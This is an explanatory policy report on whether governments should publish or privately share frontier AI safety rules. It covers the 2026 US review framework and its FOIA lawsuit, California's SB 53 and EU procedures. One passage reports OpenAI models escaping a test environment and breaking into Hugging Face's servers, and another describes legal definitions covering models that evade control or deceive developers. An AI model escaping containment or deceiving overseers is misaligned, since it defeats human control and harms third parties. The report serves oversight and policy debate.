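# Should governments publish their safety rules for frontier AI or share them only with companies? Lessons from financial regulation

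## What are frontier AI safety rules, and what would it mean to publish them?

Frontier AI safety rules are the duties, procedures and tests that governments apply to the most capable AI models to limit severe harm from them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available when its developer builds it. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualify, but a program that only reads X-rays or flags card fraud does not. Governments differ in how much of their rules they publish. The European Union puts its criteria in a public statute. In the summer of 2026, the United States finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release (the White House framework) and showed it only to selected companies. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and pipelines faced the same choice much earlier, and they have usually published some parts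 of their rules and withheld others.

Governments want to see these models early mainly because the same skill can be used for attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps a hospital patch its systems, but it also helps a criminal break into them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares such models with the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Access before release gives agencies time to test a model for both kinds of use, and it gives banks or power companies time to repair the weaknesses it exposes. There is some evidence for the concern about attacks, since models under test reportedly targeted an Australian government website, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI,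 Anthropic's new AI models*. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary review will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the class of models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the danger.

### Rules, guidance and voluntary frameworks

A binding rule creates a legal duty, and whoever breaks it faces a penalty. In the United States, an agency can make one only if Congress has given it the power by statute. Guidance explains how an agency reads a law or plans to use its discretion, and ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observed that policy statements, a kind of guidance, are at times barely distinguishable from binding rules. For that reason, it said, many agencies invite public comment on them even where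 the law does not require it.

A voluntary framework imposes no duty on companies, which choose whether to take part. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), called for such a framework and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

Several lawyers and analysts doubt that companies are free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She notes that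 an export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer. Mint, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British government's testing institute until American officials had tested them, and that Anthropic appears to have complied.

Anthropic's apparent compliance with one reported request does not prove coercion, and the company may have had its own reasons. But a developer whose products the government has already switched off once will feel less free to refuse a "voluntary" request than a developer that risks nothing by refusing. When refusal carries that much risk, the framework affects participants much as a rule would, so the reasons for publishing rules also apply to it.

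### Five layers of a safety regime

A demand to "publish the rules" can refer to duties and thresholds, procedure, test methods, findings about a particular company, or outcomes. A government can publish any one of these and withhold the others.

Duties and thresholds determine who must do what, and for which models. A threshold is the level of computing power, capability or size at which a rule begins to apply. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a training run of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while De Mooy lists several American proposals that use 10²⁶. Developers can calculate such a figure before training starts, which is a major advantage, but it is a crude measure of danger. Developers can keep their training just below the threshold, more efficient algorithms get more capability from the same computation, and a little further training afterwards can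 make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Executive Order 14409 instead tied its threshold to a model's skill at cyber operations, as measured by a classified process. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another law firm's note, contrasts this with the EU's publicly available criteria.

Procedure means who decides, by when, and how a decision can be appealed. The American order makes some of this public. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models the review covers, and developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", the organisations cleared for early access. Ropes & Gray stress that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. De Mooy finds the rest of the procedure missing: when the 30 days begin, what justifies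 an extension, what happens when time runs out, and how a developer can challenge a decision.

Test methods are the tasks, models and scoring that a regulator uses to judge whether a product meets the standard. The order's "classified benchmarking process" is an example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark for cyber skills might use deliberately flawed computer systems that a model tries to break into. Under the order, officials share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice with the officials.

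Findings are about one company or one model. The small Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used to publish reports on how particular systems performed. It has stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public.

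Finally, outcomes are the numbers of models the government reviewed, delayed and restricted. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who chose to mention it. De Mooy proposes yearly unclassified statistics on the number, length and results of reviews, and prompt notice whenever a review ends in a restriction.

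Export controls show that a government can publish some layers and keep others secret. De Mooy recalls that for decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures at which its controls applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether they needed a licence without learning how the government judged the technology. A regulator could also publish a test but keep each company's score private, or publish the number of decisions it made without naming anyone.

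The separation is harder to maintain when the threshold is itself a test score. Announcing that the review covers every model scoring above 70 on a secret test would tell a developer almost nothing. De Mooy proposes describing the relevant capability categories and the standard of evidence in unclassified terms, and adding a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

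### Who might see the confidential parts

Withholding a document from the public still leaves open who else may read it. At least five audiences are possible:

- everyone, which includes researchers, customers and allied governments, but also criminals and rival states;
- legislators in closed session, who can change the law or cut a budget but cannot freely repeat what they have read;
- cleared auditors, who check on behalf of others whether a company or an agency does what it claims;
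- all regulated companies, so that every firm under a duty knows its content;
- selected companies, which officials choose.

The answer can differ by layer. A legislator may need to know how often officials extended a review but not what the test questions were, while an auditor can hardly check a company's results without seeing how the test works. Six AI firms that signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

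Sharing rules with selected companies is different from sharing them with all regulated companies, and the difference matters a good deal to a small developer. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details of the White House framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. An uninvited firm has no more access to the details than the general public, even if its next model might qualify.

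### The duty to make law known

*The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, contains a well-known modern argument that a government must tell people its laws, which lawyers call promulgation. Fuller imagines a king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways, one of which is keeping them secret. According to INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, Rex's subjects object because they want to know in advance which acts are illegal so that they can avoid them. Fuller concludes that a total failure in any of the eight ways produces something that is not properly called a legal system, and that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that the ruler keeps secret from them.

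Philosophers have disputed this from the start. *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, objects that a state can have laws which nobody is morally obliged to obey. The notes add that a criminal boss would also have to give henchmen clear and known orders, so the eight principles may describe effective command and have little to do with morality. But the notes accept that the rule of law depends on the eight principles. The criminal boss example doesn't support secrecy either, since the henchmen still have to know the rules they must follow.

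Fuller's argument from obligation applies only to those who must obey a rule, so a government could satisfy it by briefing every AI developer subject to the rule and telling the public nothing. Another of Fuller's principles, that officials should act in line with the declared rules, supports sharing them more widely, because outsiders cannot check whether officials apply a rule as written unless they can read it.

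American law contains a duty to publish as well as the principle. In the 1930s, *Government in Ignorance of the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argued that regulations with the force of law had become so numerous that citizens and their lawyers needed full and prompt information about them. The main statute today is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 552 (official text at GovInfo) requires each agency to publish certain information, including its procedures and substantive rules, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, "for the guidance of the public". If an agency fails to publish required material there, that material cannot bind people who lacked actual and timely notice of it, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Freedom of Information Act*.

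Section 553 adds notice and comment. The agency announces a proposed rule, names its legal authority and sets out the rule's terms or subject. Anyone interested may send comments, which the agency considers before issuing the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. It normally does so at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Any interested person may later petition the agency to amend or repeal the rule, according to the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*.

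A voluntary framework may fall outside these duties for several reasons. Section 553 exempts general statements of policy, matters relating to contracts, and military or foreign affairs functions. Any of these exemptions could plausibly cover a scheme that companies join by agreement and in which the NSA director makes the central decision on behalf of the Department of War. The agency may also skip the Federal Register notice if it names the people subject to the rule and they have actual notice of it. A private briefing might meet that condition, but only if it reached every developer the rule covers. Properly classified material is exempt from section 552 altogether.

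The fact that a framework is voluntary is, on its own, a weak reason to keep it secret. ACUS's *Strengthening the Informational and Notice-Giving Functions of the Federal Register* (1976) pointed out that the statute's definition of a "rule", read literally, covers any agency statement on law or policy. Policy statements are exempt from the comment period, but ACUS noted that agencies must still publish them. Calling a framework a statement of policy therefore explains why officials took no public comments, but they need some further ground, such as classification, to keep the public from reading it. Critics call rules that a government applies without publishing "secret law", and American courts have their own doctrine on it.

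### Two cases to test

Those who favour publication claim that hidden rules are unfair, easy to abuse and probably worse than published ones. De Mooy argues that a developer cannot meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand, and that the hospitals, banks and universities that build on a model can lose it without warning. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), a statement by a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the White House framework, warns that an administration can use undisclosed criteria to reward friendly companies and punish others. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. According to a Semafor column, nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and keeping the whole process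 secret does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models. Advocates also expect publication to improve the rules, because outsiders could catch errors that officials and companies have missed.

One argument for confidential sharing is that a detailed account of which hacking skills the government tests for would also show a rival state which ones it does not. The same Semafor column accepts the comparison with medicines but argues that the real use of early review is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. It adds that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so there is not yet much of a standard to hide. Two further claims come from older fields of regulation, namely that companies speak more openly to an official who will not repeat what they say, and that a firm that knows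 the test in advance can prepare for it and neglect the underlying danger. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, asserted a broader discretion without giving a reason for using it, saying that the material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The arguments about attackers, candour and test preparation apply mainly to test methods and findings about particular companies. It is much harder to see how they would justify hiding a deadline, a right of appeal or a yearly count of decisions.

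## What has the US government kept private, and what is known about it?

The Trump administration published the order behind its review of frontier models but has kept private almost everything officials produced under it. The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. In the order, the president asked for less secrecy than officials have since practised.

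Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create the classified benchmarking process and the voluntary framework. The benchmarking process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before deciding which models qualify, the NSA director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who runs the White House's cyber policy office (ONCD). Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the trusted partners that will receive it early. The government's access is subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

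The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. It does not classify the framework, but Axios pointed out that it does not require anyone to publish the framework either.

The order counts the 30 days of government access back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so a model could reach the public well over a month after the government first received it. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that objects to its treatment would need some other legal ground.

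Trump had turned down a stricter version. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reported that he cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the draft would weaken America's lead in AI. That draft would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. So the voluntary design was, at least formally, a deliberate choice.

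### Reviews before there was a framework

Officials began restricting models well before they finished the framework. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and at first gave it only to a limited group of organisations to search for security flaws. In June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of the newer Mythos 5 with added safeguards. On 12 June, ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing of models, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent Anthropic a directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

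Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply and that public access was suspended worldwide as a result. It also alleges that nobody had ever used this export control authority on an AI model. A complaint gives one side's version, but other sources confirm the main event. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government had effectively taken both models off the market.

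Anthropic disputed the reason for the ban. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company said that other models already on the market had the capability in question and that cyber defenders used it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

Officials at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for organisations they had designated as trusted partners, without publishing the names or the criteria. On 30 June, the bureau lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He also wrote that Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. Anthropic took on these continuing commitments a month before the framework that was supposed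 to set the terms of cooperation.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. The company said it limited the release at the government's request. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, says OpenAI made the decision under pressure and quotes its objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The same article cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government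 its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

In the week Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Only press reports describe the instruction, but it is consistent with the halt in publication that the Associated Press later reported.

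On 14 July, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. A separate section of the order had called for it. The press release named no participating company, terms of participation or legal authority. Protect Democracy argues that the clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September. At the launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

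### The briefing of 4 August

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework was complete and that a meeting was planned for the next day.

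Regulators ordinarily consult the firms they regulate on drafts, and notice and comment exists partly for that purpose. Here, though, three of the companies the framework is most likely to cover could propose changes, while their smaller competitors, their customers and outside researchers could not.

White House staff met the invited companies on 4 August. Forlini's sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Google to the companies that would know the details. Also on 4 August, three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The White House declined to comment.

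Accounts of the meeting differ on whether the text was final. The official had called it complete, but Forlini wrote that the companies reviewed "the current draft" and discussed holding another event. Government records now date the document 31 July, which fits the official's account better, though officials may have revised it since. The distinction matters legally because American law gives drafts more protection from disclosure than finished policies.

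On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. In mid-October, Conner's open questions still included which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The freedom-of-information suit

The Freedom of Information Act, part of section 552 of the Administrative Procedure Act, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

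Protect Democracy sent its requests on 7 August to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and said so in its complaint. The case therefore concerns the procedural and contractual parts of the review, which officials would normally find hardest to justify keeping secret.

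The group also asked the agencies to expedite its request, because it expected each new model to go through the review before they answered an ordinary request. ONCD replied on 17 August that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. The science office asked the group to send its request another way, and the other two agencies missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite it. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington.

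By 15 September, the group had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the terms that GOLD EAGLE participants accept, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding 30 records, 60 pages in total, and could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

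With the letter came a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision that Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) cited when it demanded such a list in advance. The index deals with an obvious difficulty in these cases, which is that a requester cannot argue about a document without knowing that it exists or what kind of document it is. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI lawsuits and incidents, summarises the entries:

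| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners (emails and one Commerce Department letter) | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

Each exemption makes a different claim:

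- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. ONCD wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage".
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the same law on which GOLD EAGLE appears to depend.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. ONCD's argument was that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, which it had received for national security purposes.
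- Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within the government. ONCD claimed the privileges for communications with the president, for deliberation before a decision, and for exchanges between lawyer and client.

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The order classifies only the benchmarks, and when reporters asked about the framework, the White House official replied that the government did not have to broadcast it just because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or the remark may have referred to only part of it. But if only part of the document is classified, it is odd that ONCD found nothing in its seven pages that it could release.

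Exemption 5 raises a similar difficulty. Its deliberative process privilege protects advice that officials exchange before making a decision, so it suits a draft much better than a framework that officials have called complete and reviewed with the companies expected to follow it. The other two privileges might still apply, and a court would have to consider each separately.

Although ONCD released none of the records, the index contains some new information. The earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's restricted launch and five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were already clearing partners before the rules for doing so were finished. The index also refers to customer lists, which suggests that candidates come from the developers' existing customers and that the government then approves or rejects them. If so, an organisation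 that buys nothing from a leading AI company has little chance of becoming a trusted partner, even if it would be useful in defending a power grid.

Asked for records showing the legal basis for the two programmes, ONCD pointed to the draft of 24 May, which includes a discussion of legal authorities between its staff and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Trump had rejected an earlier draft three days before. The index lists no later legal analysis of the final framework and no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. Such records may exist under other names or in other offices, but the request named both subjects and went to four agencies, including those most likely to hold them.

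As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. They remain the government's position, and a judge may accept all or part of it.

### Reasons, and guesses at reasons

Officials have said very little about why the framework should be secret. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. That is a reason for withholding test methods, but nobody in the lawsuit has requested those. The fullest official explanation so far is in the letter of 30 October, which came almost three months after the decision and gives legal grounds written for a court case.

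Forlini wrote that the administration might be keeping the rules private for national security reasons or because it did not want comments from outside researchers, and that it was unclear which. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. The Semafor column mentioned earlier suggested that the government wants a head start in cyber operations.

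The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, offers the darkest interpretation. It argues that hidden criteria would let a president hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which he or his family had invested. Adam Conner wrote both the think tank's article and the *Lawfare* piece on the open questions, so they are not independent sources. He presents the scenario as a hypothetical and gives no evidence that it has happened. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He argues that, whatever anyone's motives, outsiders cannot tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one without published rules.

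Congress has responded mostly with letters and bills. Several senators asked the administration for information about the framework, and members have introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts to address the problem. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe" from AI. Outside Congress, more than 25 organisations signed a joint letter about the framework in September, but none of these efforts had led the administration to release the text.

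The administration has published a different agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord, which six firms signed on 29 September. It is also voluntary, and is one page long. On 3 December, officials and the signers agreed on dates for carrying it out, and CNA reported a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors. The public can therefore see whether a company has missed that deadline, though it is less clear what the auditors will be able to check. The Accord is evidence that voluntary agreements with AI developers don't have to be confidential. However, seven pages on how an intelligence agency handles unreleased models might contain much more sensitive information than a one-page statement of commitments, which may contain none.

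### What the public knows about each layer

The public's information about the framework's duties and thresholds comes from the order and some leaks, which do not quite match. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models (those whose developers do not release them for others to run and modify) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The order makes no exception for open models and refers only to cyber capabilities, whereas national security risk could also include biological weapons. Developers who were not briefed cannot tell whether the framework narrows the order, widens it or does some of both. Those who were briefed may know only slightly more if the key terms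 really are undefined.

More has emerged about procedure. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes sense for testing, since later training can change what a model does, but it puts the review in the last weeks before a launch, when a delay hurts a company most. Fortune also reported that various administration officials would run the review. That could be consistent with the order, which has the NSA director decide which models qualify but does not name one agency to examine them. Nobody outside the government knows who settles disagreements among those officials. The White House also has not said whether an allied government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

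The government has kept its test methods almost entirely secret, as the order was meant to ensure. Protect Democracy points out that this has a drawback even for people who accept that the tests should be classified. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reconstructions within about six weeks, but researchers working to prevent another escape cannot tell whether the government's review covers that kind of failure. Officials could publish a list of the risks they examine without releasing any test questions.

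The government has published no findings about any model reviewed under the framework. The public knows about particular models only through the companies, which choose what to disclose.

Outcomes have become public in the same haphazard way. Anthropic's suspension was impossible to hide because customers lost access. OpenAI and Google announced their own dealings with the government, and the 28 withheld messages indicate that officials kept clearing trusted partners until at least mid-September. There is no official count of models reviewed, reviews that ran past 30 days or releases that officials delayed. If a developer quietly dropped a model after an unfavourable review, the public would have no way to find out.

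## How do US states, the European Union and the United Kingdom divide public rules from private reports?

California and the European Union have passed AI safety laws that anyone can read. Frontier developers must obey these laws whether or not they take part in the White House framework. Both laws also require reports that only officials see. The United Kingdom has no such law, and its government tests models by agreement with their developers.

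### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year and must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply.

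A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

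The Legislature itself defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

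A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

Companies may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Suppose a framework states the score on a virology test at which extra safeguards apply. A company that removed the number would have to write something like "we have withheld a test score because it could help someone build a weapon", so readers would at least know that a score exists. The White House's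 cyber office gave a similar account of its 30 withheld records only after Protect Democracy had sued. But SB 53 doesn't require any official to approve a redaction, or even to see the removed text.

Some reports go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Developers can use a model in-house for months before releasing it, so these summaries may describe the systems that outsiders know least about. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

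All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law does not cover the incident reports, the internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to explain any limit it places on public access to official records. The explanation in SB 53 is a single sentence stating that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It does not explain why every such report should stay confidential permanently, but legislators had to write it into the law, where anyone can dispute it.

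From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The exemption from the records law does not cover these yearly reports. Since only a few companies are large frontier developers, readers may still be able to identify them without their names, and officials who worry about that could publish little more than a count.

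California's count may also leave out incidents that most people would expect it to include, quite possibly even the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported an injury from the break-in. It might still qualify under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

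### The first year of SB 53, and the laws it inspired

More than a year after the governor signed SB 53, California still has important decisions to make about how the law will work. Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others (2026) list several in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The decisions include which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The report's title describes the idea behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

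Verification is the less developed part. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. After the work was done, one of the writers moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. These organisations have a direct interest in the report's conclusions, which is relevant context for its description of SB 53 as a "critical first step".

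According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest the law counts as large.

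SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If an agreement to take part in the federal review under the White House framework counted as such a contract, a nondisclosure term in it might override part of the law's duty to publish. Whether that could happen depends on the terms of participation, which the government has withheld.

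New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the state's banks and insurers, will oversee AI developers and issue yearly reports on them. Illinois' SB 315 follows the same pattern but adds outside auditors.

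### The European Union's rulebook and its private files

European officials receive much fuller documents than Californian officials do, although the public may receive less in Europe than in California. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training material and prepare technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

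A Code of Practice explains how to do this. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

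Under that chapter, a company writes one safety framework and a separate report for each model. It gives both in full to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the company may black out passages in it only where national security law requires it. Companies publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries may leave out anything that would weaken the company's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

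So the same company may have to publish its framework in California with some redactions, but only a summary in the European Union. The AI Office, however, reads the complete framework, while California's officials have no automatic right to the redacted passages. For companies subject to both laws, each law partly fills the other's gaps, although neither legislature designed it to. The exception for national security law could open a new gap, because if American officials classify what they find out about a model, its developer may be unable to tell the AI Office.

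The European Commission has also published the procedure it will follow when it examines a model itself. The procedure is set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Any decision that demands access to a model must state the technical means of access and the deadline. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

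The European Commission can appoint outside experts to test AI models. These experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and the developer may object if it doubts an expert's independence. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then read the documents cited in those findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the developer names in advance, may normally read the whole unredacted file, but they cannot show it to their client.

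Most of this matches what De Mooy found missing from the American order, such as time limits and a way to contest a decision. It is also a practical answer to the problem of how a company can defend itself against evidence it is not allowed to see.

The Commission could publish the procedure without publishing its tests. The regulation lets it order a developer to switch off any logging that would record how the evaluators use the model, so that the company can't read the test questions from its own servers. A developer can therefore know who will test its model, by when and with what access, without knowing what the evaluators will ask the model to do.

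### What Brussels has disclosed since August

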